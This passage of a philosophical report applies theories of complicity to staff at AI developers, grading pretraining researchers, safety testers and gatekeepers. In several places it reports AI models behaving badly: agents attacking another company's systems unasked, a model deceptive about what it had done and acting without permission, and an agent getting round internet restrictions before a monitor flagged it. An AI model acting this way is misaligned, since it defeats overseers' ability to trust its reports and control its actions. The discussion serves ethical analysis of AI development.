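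At Dresden, no crew changed the outcome, but each airman meant to do his part in the raid, and for Kutz that makes each of them accountable for the firebombing. It doesn't follow that each deserves as much blame as someone who burned down a city alone. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz (2000) says that taking part only meets a "threshold condition". It makes a person accountable in some form, but the form depends on how that person stands in relation to the victims and to the people responding. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests what the airmen might owe: regret, memory, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Something would be wrong with an airman who felt none of this because his own bombs hadn't changed the death toll.

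Lepora and Goodin also hold the crews responsible for the firebombing, but they are more likely to disagree with Kutz about the mechanics who loaded the planes. If a mechanic meant to do his part in the raid, Kutz can hold him accountable for the firebombing, whereas Lepora and Goodin might grade only how much he helped.

### Knowing help from outside

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. A person participates in a project from the inside but can contribute to it from the outside. Their example in *On Complicity and Compromise* is Britain asking the United States to lend it ships for its war with Germany. The United States can contribute to the British war effort by lending the ships, without joining the war. They think knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity.

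The objection is strongest for outsiders. The petrol station attendant who overhears the plan and fills the tank is selling petrol, not trying to do his part in a robbery. On Kutz's principle he may not be accountable for the robbery at all, even though he knew exactly what he was helping with.

Kutz gives his best answer in a later work on criminal law, *Causeless complicity* (2007). He points out that almost anything one person does can help or encourage another person's crime. Requiring a particular state of mind keeps the law from covering far too many people and makes it more predictable. He also thinks the accomplice's state of mind unites all the cases. A guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm and a friend who shouts encouragement do very different things, but both direct their conduct towards someone else's crime. Kutz sees strong arguments against convicting people who know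 about a crime but don't intend to help it. If there is a case for relaxing the standard, he thinks it applies to the American government lawyers whose memoranda helped loosen the limits on interrogation before the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because the risks were extremely high and military lawyers had clearly pointed them out.

This is a convincing reason for courts to be cautious, but it is weaker against Lepora and Goodin, who claim only that someone who knowingly contributes has a case to answer. The attendant may have a good answer, or deserve very little blame.

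Lawson tries to extend Kutz's principle to people who contribute knowingly. On his version, they are accountable for the harm their contributions cause together, whatever difference each person makes. His main example is motorists, whose combined emissions help to change the climate. Kutz excludes them because nobody aims at climate change, so no motorist intends to do a part in it. Lawson replies that accountability should depend on how people ought to understand what they are doing. Barrera also builds on Kutz. According to Farrell, Barrera finds the Catholic principle inadequate for harms that build up from many small market transactions without anyone organising them.

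But the extension weakens Kutz's reason for holding people accountable for one another's acts. The Dresden airmen were carrying out a raid together, whereas most motorists would prefer that the others stayed at home. It isn't clear why knowing that other people drive should make someone accountable for their emissions as well as her own. Lawson admits that his account would probably fail as a theory of collective action, but he thinks the need to assign blame should come first. Lepora and Goodin can more simply count the motorist as a contributor and give her very little blame.

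### Whether intention outranks contribution

The Catholic doctrine gives intention priority over contribution, whereas Lepora and Goodin add the two together. Like the Catholic writers, Kutz makes intention decisive, but he requires only an intention to take part, which is much easier to have than an intention that the wrong succeed.

Catholic doctrine gives priority to intention in judging what people may do, which is a separate question from how much blame they deserve. The cousin who gives the gang gloves because he hopes the robbery succeeds cooperates formally, so he acts wrongly. The indifferent arms dealer who supplies the only gun for a murder cooperates materially, but he also acts wrongly, because his profit can't justify helping with a murder. The rule that formal cooperation is always wrong doesn't imply that the cousin is worse than the dealer, so the doctrine is compatible with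 Lepora and Goodin's view that the dealer deserves more blame.

The two views conflict when intending a wrong would do a lot of good. Watt imagines a spy who lets an enemy soldier find a lever. The soldier thinks that pulling it will gas innocent civilians, but the lever is harmless, and pulling it distracts him in a way that saves lives. Watt argues that the spy acts wrongly, although nobody gets hurt, because intending the soldier to pull the lever is formal cooperation. On Watt's view, this holds even if the soldier just enjoys pulling levers and doesn't care who dies.

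Lepora and Goodin could accept that the spy contributed to something wrong, since the soldier was willing to kill people for fun. They would then weigh that against the lives saved, and would almost certainly judge the spy favorably. Their verdict is easier to believe than Watt's. Watt can reply that a good end doesn't justify inviting someone to act wickedly. That is a reason to count the invitation against the spy, but it is much harder to see why it should outweigh the lives he saved.

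### Whether someone who makes no difference can be fully complicit

Kutz discusses a New Zealand man called Larkin, who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. He went to keep watch outside without telling them. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, too late to be an accomplice. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice even though the burglars didn't know about him and never needed a warning.

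Lepora and Goodin can agree, because Larkin's help could have mattered. Kutz likewise accepts that complicity requires a kind of act that could have contributed to the crime. Gardner disagrees with all three, because he thinks assistance must actually help.

They also agree about help that fails by bad luck. In an American case from 1894, the brothers-in-law of a judge called Tally meant to kill a man, and Tally sent a telegram to stop an operator from delivering a warning to him. The brothers-in-law killed the man. Kutz considers a version in which a broken wire stops Tally's telegram but the killers succeed anyway. Tally would not be an accomplice under the traditional common law, but he would be guilty of murder under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws. Kutz prefers the code's answer because Tally did the same thing in both versions. Lepora and Goodin's foresight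 standard also supports it, since Tally had no reason to expect the wire to break.

Kutz disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about how much such a person answers for. In Lepora and Goodin's scheme, Larkin's centrality depends on how likely it was that the burglars would need him, and it could be tiny. But if he counts as taking part, Kutz holds him accountable for the whole burglary.

Gilbert finds this claim hard to accept if Kutz means that anyone could blame a single airman for the destruction of Dresden, and she thinks he has told us very little if he means only that onlookers could reproach the airman for it. Kutz's idea of a threshold partly answers her objection, because an airman can be accountable for the raid without deserving all the blame for it. But it also makes "fully complicit" a weaker charge than it sounds.

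Bazargan-Forward thinks Kutz is on the right track but proposes a different basis for complicity. A person who gets someone else to act for her can be liable for what that person foreseeably does, whether or not she caused it. Each donor to a fund for hiring a hitman could therefore be liable for the murder, even if no single donation was necessary, because the hitman is acting for all of them. Authorisation seems a better reason for treating the donors as fully complicit than their intention to take part, because Larkin also meant to take part but never authorised the burglars to do anything.

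### Whether participation comes in degrees

If everyone who takes part in a wrong is accountable for all of it, it is hard to see how one participant could be more complicit than another. Kutz gives the example of a company that sells landmines for use in foreign wars. Its vice-president for sales, an engineer and a shipping clerk all take part in selling the mines.

Kutz thinks the vice-president is more accountable than the engineer because her job requires her to aim at selling the mines. She has to encourage customers to buy them, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are, whereas the engineer can think of himself as just making control modules. Kutz also distinguishes executive intentions, which aim at the whole outcome and direct what others do, from subsidiary intentions, which aim at only a part of it.

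Lawson turns this into a way of grading. He first considers how far a person's role commits them to treating the collective outcome as worth achieving for its own sake. By that standard, the vice-president ranks above the engineer and the engineer above the clerk. He then considers how much each person caused, but only in comparison with others in the same role. An engineer who builds more mines than a colleague may deserve more blame than that colleague, but the extra output doesn't make him rank with the vice-president.

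He argues that causal contribution alone can't produce this ranking. The company needs someone to ship the mines as much as it needs someone to sell them. The clerk might even work twelve-hour shifts while the vice-president comes in occasionally to make a few decisions, yet most people would still hold the vice-president more responsible.

But a company can need a job done without needing the particular person doing it, as with the doctors at the fertility clinic. The vice-president might have customers who would deal only with her, which would make her more central than the clerk. Lepora and Goodin could also count her part in making the company's plans. So contribution can explain more of the ranking than Lawson allows.

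Lawson's approach has an advantage if the vice-president is as easy to replace as the clerk. Her centrality is then low, but her job still commits her to getting mines sold in a way that the clerk's does not. However, his approach can miss differences between people in the same role. One clerk might admire the company's mines and hope they sell well, while another hates them and is looking for a different job. If they ship the same number of boxes, they get the same grade on Lawson's test, but Lepora and Goodin can distinguish them by how far they share the company's purpose.

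## Which wrong is graded, and whether capabilities researchers commit it

In the fourth chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin start from a wrongful principal action and grade other people's acts by how they relate to it. If there is no wrongful action, there is nothing to be complicit in. Nobody disputes that robbing a bank is wrong, so anyone grading the lookout or the locksmith can go straight to asking how much each of them helped. Whether building advanced AI is wrong is disputed, so even if a pretraining researcher is central to a new model, that alone doesn't show that they are complicit in anything.

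The blame formula leads to the same conclusion. In the version Joseph Reagle gives in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a badness factor of zero cancels the contribution. It doesn't cancel the separate term for shared purpose, but that term measures how far someone shares the wrongdoer's wrongful aims, which don't exist if there is no wrong.

The principal wrong that critics accuse developers of is taking a risk with other people's lives. An AI catastrophe can't be the principal wrong, because it is an outcome, like the firestorm at Dresden, and because it hasn't happened. A driver who runs a red light does something wrong even if the junction turns out to be empty, so a developer could be acting wrongly now even if its models never hurt anyone. The risk must also be unjustified, since an ambulance driver with a dying patient may be right to run the same light.

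### Building, releasing and racing

A critic could accuse a developer of at least three different acts:

| The wrong | Who commits it | The pretraining researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Building a system that carries an unjustified risk of catastrophe | The executives who approve the training and the staff who carry it out | Probably a co-principal |
| Releasing such a system | The executives who decide to release it | A contributor |
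| Racing, so that other developers must speed up too | The executives who set the pace, at each company that races | Usually a contributor |

Pretraining is a large part of building a model. A researcher who does it with hundreds of colleagues, under a plan they all follow, is in the lookout's position, even if she did not help draw up the plan. A university researcher who published a method that the developer later used would be only a contributor, because she was not carrying out the developer's plan.

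If the researcher is a co-principal, Lepora and Goodin hold her and several hundred others each responsible for the whole wrong. Someone in her first month at the company hardly seems as responsible as its chief executive, but centrality and the other measures can't distinguish between them, because those measures apply only to contributors.

Models can do harm before release, so it is hard to avoid this by saying that the wrong begins only then. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, discusses the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

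The release description suits misuse better. Whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon depends partly on the safeguards in place when the public gets access to it, and the pretraining researcher doesn't choose those. The description also affects which of a company's acts count. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), by the end of November Anthropic had put the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, on hold until it could get better at flagging misuse. If the wrong is releasing models, Anthropic had stopped committing it with new ones for the time being, but if the wrong is building them, the hold changes little, because Anthropic still planned to start pretraining its next model in January.

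Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, accuses the company of racing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has sped up the whole industry by advancing the frontier itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. On this description, a company can be both a principal in its own racing and a contributor to whatever its rivals build in response.

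The researcher makes training more efficient, and a company can use that efficiency either to launch sooner or to test for longer. The executives make that choice, so she is usually a contributor to the race. A research lead who drives a team to beat a rival's launch helps set the pace and looks more like a co-principal.

Building is the most basic of the three charges, because releasing a safe system, or racing to make one, wouldn't threaten a catastrophe. It also covers dangers that arise before release. But this charge makes hundreds of people co-principals and leaves no way to grade them.

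### Whether building it is wrong

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

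Two people still at Anthropic supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human abilities. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, so Hubinger's estimate is not an outlier.

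These numbers are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. Even so, 5% would be an extraordinary risk to impose on people who never agreed to it. Hubinger's remarks also concern future systems. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low.

Coxon's evidence is more limited than his language suggests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also left before any of his shares vested, which is a good reason to think he was sincere.

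Amodei defends building at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold a model back. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he said that AI could turn against people's interests, but that this was not inevitable and the odds were good if people acted carefully.

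He also thinks that refusing to build would do harm, because people would go without cures for diseases or authoritarian governments would build AI first. He thinks a careful company can improve the others through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way can make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

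The disagreement centers on this last step, and the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency and publishing useful alignment research, but still finds its net effect on the world hard to justify. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also admits that a company can lead a race to the top without having the best models, though he thinks it has less influence. Mowshowitz uses this second admission against him, because it means that justifying Anthropic's existence isn't enough to justify its being in front. Someone would also have to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and nobody seems to have measured either.

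The two sides are closer on racing than on building. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless", and since September he has argued that the whole industry must slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped.

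Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour won't help much, because the driver needs to stop. The comparison works only if the edge is close and the driver has no way of seeing it. Amodei wants more time because he thinks researchers can learn to see it by studying today's models.

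### If the defenders are right

If Amodei is right about Anthropic, the risk it takes is justified, the badness factor is zero, and nobody who works there or invests in it is complicit in building. Because there would be no wrong for them to contribute to, they would be in a better position than Schindler, who kept some pro tanto blame for contributing to one.

But Amodei's defence doesn't clear everyone. It depends partly on the claim that other developers would build less carefully. If those developers are imposing an unjustified risk, they are committing a principal wrong, and their staff may be complicit in it. Anthropic may be complicit too, since its lead makes them move faster. Amodei can reply that Anthropic's good influence on them outweighs this. Anthropic's complicity in its rivals' wrong would then be like Schindler's, justified but still something to weigh against the good it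 does. So the conclusion that nobody is complicit requires a defence of every frontier developer, which Amodei doesn't offer.

The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how confident anyone is that there is one. Halving it because someone can't decide between the two sides would be a mistake, like a half-convinced juror asking for half the sentence. It is clearer to say, "If the critics are right, this is how complicit she is."

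### How much the researcher contributes

The measures grade only contributors, so they apply to the researcher if the wrong is releasing a dangerous system or racing to build one. This report assumes that the critics are right about one of these.

She acts voluntarily, since people with her skills can find other work, though leaving may cost her a lot of money. She also knows she is contributing. It is less clear that she knows the developer is acting wrongly, or that she is to blame for not knowing, because nobody can look up whether a risk of catastrophe is justified. If she has read both sides carefully and Amodei persuades her, she may be making a reasonable mistake, which reduces her responsibility.

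Zarkesh describes how such a mistake can become less reasonable. People who think of themselves as altruistic find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and their colleagues tend to have the same biases. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic and talking to people elsewhere. A researcher who has discussed whether her work is harmful only with her colleagues has probably not done enough to find out.

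The capabilities researcher's centrality to a release is low, because she is easy to replace and the model would almost certainly have come out without her. But she can affect the date. Suppose she finds a way to finish training three weeks sooner that her colleagues would not have found until the following year. Her work is necessary in hardly any of the ways the model could be released, but it may be necessary in most of the ways it could be released before a rival's. So she is more central if the wrong is racing than if it is releasing the model.

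Saving a company three weeks is a real contribution if giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Coxon urged researchers not to excuse themselves by saying it is all happening anyway. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish, reports that he asked them to demand different conditions instead. Amodei's account of recruitment gives them some reason to try. If companies change their practices because a few candidates mention them, researchers have more influence than their share of the work suggests. This influence isn't part of the researcher's centrality, but it makes it harder for her to justify continuing to work in silence.

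### When the model writes the code

Automating the coding doesn't make researchers less responsible for what they have a model write, just as a locksmith who buys a key-cutting machine is no less responsible for the keys he sets it to cut. Anthropic said in June 2026, in a figure Freedom Bunker repeats, that its model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. This doesn't mean people do less than a fifth of the work, because a count of code leaves out choosing the experiments, telling Claude what to write and judging the results, which people still have to do.

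Automation could raise or lower her centrality. If any colleague could have given Claude the same instructions, she is easier to replace. But if ten researchers can now do what used to take a hundred, the company may find it harder to do without any one of the ten. Amodei wrote in January that AI-written code was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's progress. A researcher with these tools might therefore bring the next model forward by more than she could without them.

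People's share of the work would fall to almost nothing only under full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models can't do this but near-future models may be able to. Even then, the researchers who helped start the process would still be responsible. Their contributions would be like the friend's introduction to the crime boss, which came long before the robbery but made it very hard to call off.

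### Choices that remain and methods that spread

Many choices lie between pretraining and a catastrophe. The company has to train the model further, test it and decide whether to release it. After that, someone has to misuse it or lose control of it. These steps lower the researcher's proximity as long as each offers a realistic chance of preventing the harm.

Some routes to harm are shorter. At Hugging Face, the agents did their damage before anyone had to decide about a release. A model that helps to build its successor could also pass on dangerous tendencies while it is still inside the company. Anthropic now bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives people another chance to stop, which makes the researcher's contribution a little less likely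 to lead to harm.

How reversible her contribution is depends largely on whether it stays secret. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't recall a training method that she has published or a rival has copied, or stolen weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect the next model's weights.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese developers in this way. If so, even a secret method can help other companies, because they can train on the answers of the model it produced. The method that saved one developer three weeks could then bring forward dangerous systems at several companies.

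The researcher is mostly a plan-taker in the company's strategy, though she may plan her own experiments. Her responsiveness is high because much of her job is noticing and fixing what is wrong with the training, like the technician who corrects the drawings for the bomb. Together, the measures suggest that she contributes little to whether a dangerous model comes out and rather more to how soon.

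### Shared purpose when nobody wants the catastrophe

Bank robbers want the money, but hardly anyone at an AI developer wants a catastrophe. If sharing the purpose meant wanting the harm, the researcher and the chief executive would both score zero on shared purpose. By the standard of *On Complicity and Compromise*, the researcher would still be complicit because she knowingly contributed, but shared purpose would no longer help to distinguish her from anyone else.

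The wrong is reckless, meaning the wrongdoer knowingly takes an unjustified risk for the sake of something else. Suppose two friends race each other across town for a bet, running every red light, and each has a passenger reading the map. None of the four wants to hit anyone. One passenger badly wants to win the bet, while the other just wants a lift home. The passenger who wants to win seems worse, because he shares the aim for which his driver is endangering people. But a paramedic who shares an ambulance driver's aim of reaching the hospital is no worse for sharing it, even if the driver goes too fast.

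At an AI developer, the shared aim could be the risk, the product or the race. The risk is a poor candidate, since people there accept it without wanting it. Nearly all of them want the product, but wanting a model that helps to cure diseases is as innocent as wanting to reach the hospital. Sharing that aim shouldn't add to anyone's blame, even if the company pursues it recklessly. This leaves the race. If racing is the wrong, getting there first is the wrongful aim, and people at the same company can share it to very different degrees.

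Some people want to win the race for the sake of safety, which complicates the grading. Coxon says this is the usual view at Anthropic. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but a researcher might still hope for that. On Helen Watt's view of cooperation in evil, the researcher's good motive wouldn't help her if racing is wrong, because she intends the racing as a means. Lepora and Goodin can say more plausibly that she shares some of the racers' purpose, but less than a colleague who wants to win for money or glory.

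*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, offers some evidence of what researchers want. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed it and called for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. According to The Straits Times, Amodei also signed, and the signatories wanted the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

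The letter is good evidence that its signatories don't want a race for its own sake, but weaker evidence of what guides their work. Shopkeepers who would all like to close at six may stay open until nine because the shop across the road does. They would gladly sign a petition for a common closing time, but would keep competing for customers until they got one. Researchers who want a slowdown that binds everyone may likewise work as fast as they can in the meantime.

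Signing a letter is also a small sacrifice compared with resigning, and a slowdown may suit a company that is already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the laws Amodei proposes on similar grounds, because he thinks they would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Zarkesh, who is much more sympathetic to a slowdown, also expects each developer's views on regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree. Employees who own shares in their company have some of the same interests.

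Signing the letter suggests that researchers share less of the racers' purpose, but it also shows that they know about the danger, which increases their responsibility. Suppose two researchers do identical work, each contributing 0.1 to a wrong whose badness is 1,000. One signed the letter and understands the risk, so her responsibility is 1 and her shared purpose is 0. The other wants to win and has never thought seriously about the risk, so suppose his responsibility and shared purpose are both 0.5. If shared purpose increases the blame for whatever a person contributed, her score is 1 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100, and his is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 75.

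The researcher who asked for a slowdown scores higher because of what she knew, and she would have scored the same if she hadn't signed the letter. It still seems perverse that she should be more to blame, but the mistake is in the other researcher's score. Ignorance reduces responsibility only when it isn't culpable. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei have all described the danger in public, so a researcher at Anthropic could hardly say that he couldn't have found out. If his responsibility is also 1, his score rises to 150.

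## Safety staff

Safety staff can rarely plead ignorance, because part of their job is to find out how dangerous a model is. On knowledge alone, they are more blameworthy than the pretraining researcher. Lepora and Goodin's other measures conflict on how blameworthy safety staff are.

Suppose the wrong is releasing a dangerous model. The developer won't release a model until the safety tester's results are in, so the release seems to depend on him. He is also close to the release, because little besides the executives' decision comes after his results. On both measures he ranks above the pretraining researcher, who did her part months earlier alongside hundreds of colleagues. But he doesn't want a dangerous model to go out and may prevent its release, so it would be strange to call him more complicit than the people who made the model dangerous.

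### What happens if the tester refuses

Part of the strangeness disappears once we ask what the developer would do without him. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the tester has a 75% chance of noticing, and the developer then holds it back. The chance of a dangerous release is therefore 20% × 25% = 5%. Whether he has raised or lowered that chance depends on what would happen if he refused to run the tests:

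| If the tester refuses | Chance of a dangerous release without him | Chance with him | His centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases nothing | 0% | 5% | 1 |
| A less careful colleague runs the tests | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| The developer releases the model untested | 20% | 5% | 0 |

The tester is definitely essential if the developer would release nothing without him, but he then raises the chance of a dangerous release from zero. If the developer would release anyway, with a colleague running the tests badly or nobody running them, the tester makes a dangerous release less likely. His centrality is then zero, though, because any danger he misses would have got out without him.

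The figure for the colleague assumes that she would miss every danger he misses. If she would catch a few of them, his centrality rises above zero, even though he is still the safer choice. So a tester can be both central and protective, but the more the release depends on him, the weaker his claim that things would have been worse without him.

An essential tester therefore needs a justification, and he may well have one, because in this example about 94% of the models he passes are safe and could do a lot of good. A replaceable tester who is more careful than his replacement hardly needs a justification, since he hasn't made the wrong more likely.

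### Whether testers can stop a release

The example also assumes that the developer holds a model back when the tester finds something wrong. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission. She said it also sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

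OpenAI had reasons to release the model it held back. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and news of the decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has launched products in the past. So a company can hold back a model it wants to release because of test results.

This doesn't show that any tester had a veto. Jain said the company decided, and Mint describes the decision as rare. The faults were also bad for business, because few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. A harder test of the safety staff's power would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people, for example by helping a few users make weapons.

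OpenAI stopped the release, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. By November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI was describing GPT-6.1 Astra as postponed. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers may have prevented a wrong if the wrong is releasing dangerous models, but the decision to shelve this one changed much less if the wrong is building them.

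A check before release also misses harm that happens earlier. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that the company never meant to release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests that it is lower for unreleased models. Safety measures can still interrupt development. When one of OpenAI's agents got round its internet restrictions in September, a new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and the company paused training on its most capable models.

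Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is less encouraging. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most" and mentioned bioterrorism among his concerns. But the article doesn't mention any release that he tried and failed to stop. Staff who feel pressure may still get their way, so his statement is better evidence of what their job is like than of how often executives overrule them.

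Others share his worry. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises a November report by the news site Axios that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. OpenAI's decision in September is stronger evidence than a promise, but it is one case, and outsiders can't tell how many warnings executives have ignored.

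### When a tester becomes a gatekeeper

A tester who reports results leaves the decision to someone else, but a gatekeeper's approval is part of the decision. Suppose a bank vault opens only when two managers turn their keys together, and both join a plan to rob it. It would be absurd for either to say that he merely helped the other open it. Likewise, if a model's release needs the signatures of both the chief executive and the head of safety, and both sign, they release it together.

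A gatekeeper who knowingly approves a dangerous model therefore looks like a co-principal, responsible for the whole wrong. Giving safety staff more power thus also gives them more responsibility. A gatekeeper can avoid that responsibility by refusing to sign, which makes this result less perverse than it sounds. She also has a special duty, like the lifeguard on the crowded beach, so she is more to blame if she signs anyway.

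A gatekeeper who tested a model carefully and had no way of detecting its danger has done nothing blameworthy. It is a mistake to give all gatekeepers the same grade, because Lepora and Goodin grade acts, and a gatekeeper who blocks one model and approves the next has done two very different things.

### The case against safety work

Some critics think that even careful, honest safety work contributes to the wrong. Several software engineers have asked one of these critics whether to work at a frontier developer. The critic always says no, even to people who want to do safety research there. Remmelt (2024) makes a similar case about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*.

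Their most concrete argument is that safety work makes models easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped to develop it to make models do what people want, but the critic of frontier jobs points out that it was also a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the general point. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from being lazy, so the same training affects both how safe a model is and how useful customers find it.

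Safety work may also give a company an excuse to continue. On this view, most of it lets developers build ever more powerful models without solving the hardest problems in alignment. Remmelt adds that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, which he calls "safety-washing". He also thinks research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them.

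These arguments don't apply equally to all safety staff. Making a model more useful is mainly the work of alignment researchers, not of the testers who find its faults. A well-known researcher does more than a new recruit to make outsiders trust the company, because they already trust the researcher.

This matters for the usual reply that somebody else would take the job. A commenter on Remmelt's post argues that the replacement would probably be less skilled and care less about safety, while the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively. That is plausible for technical work but less so for trust, because a company can't easily replace a respected critic of the industry with another one.

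Remmelt answers that people shouldn't treat this as only an individual decision. If career advisers stopped recommending these companies, a whole community might become aware that the work was harmful. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs, presumably because they would lend the companies less credibility. Like the two locksmiths, safety researchers may each be replaceable but matter a great deal together. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, rejects the conclusion. He thinks a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people.

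*technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe) argues instead that, without regulation, safety research lets reckless companies move ahead, because only cautious companies choose to use it and doing so slows them down. This seems to conflict with the complaint that safety work speeds companies up by making their products better. Both can be true of different work, since a training technique may bring a product forward while a long series of tests delays it. But a critic needs to say which effect a particular job has, and can't count both against the same piece of work.

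### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepts much of the case against AI developers. In November 2025 he moved from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. These views show that he had informed himself about what he was contributing to.

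He still thinks that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, because it can set an example for the industry, publish alignment research and show the public how frontier models misbehave. He likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison is difficult, partly because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else. He is also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business.

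Carlsmith thinks that if his own work does good, it could be right to do it even at a company whose overall effect is harmful. The main objection, which he considers in a footnote, is that someone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one will normally do harm. He replies that the particular effects of a person's work can outweigh this. He doesn't try to settle in general whether joining is permissible even when the consequences are good. Instead, he relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies, including companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic.

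In Lepora and Goodin's terms, strengthening the organisation is a contribution, and the good effects of the person's own work bear on whether joining was justified on balance. Carlsmith's argument can therefore show that joining was right without showing that he isn't complicit. He would be like the aid agencies in the Rwandan camps, which could be justified in staying but were still complicit.

His intuition about people he knows is weak support, because most of us find it hard to believe that people we admire are doing something wrong. It would be more convincing to identify dangers that their work had reduced and a replacement would not have addressed.

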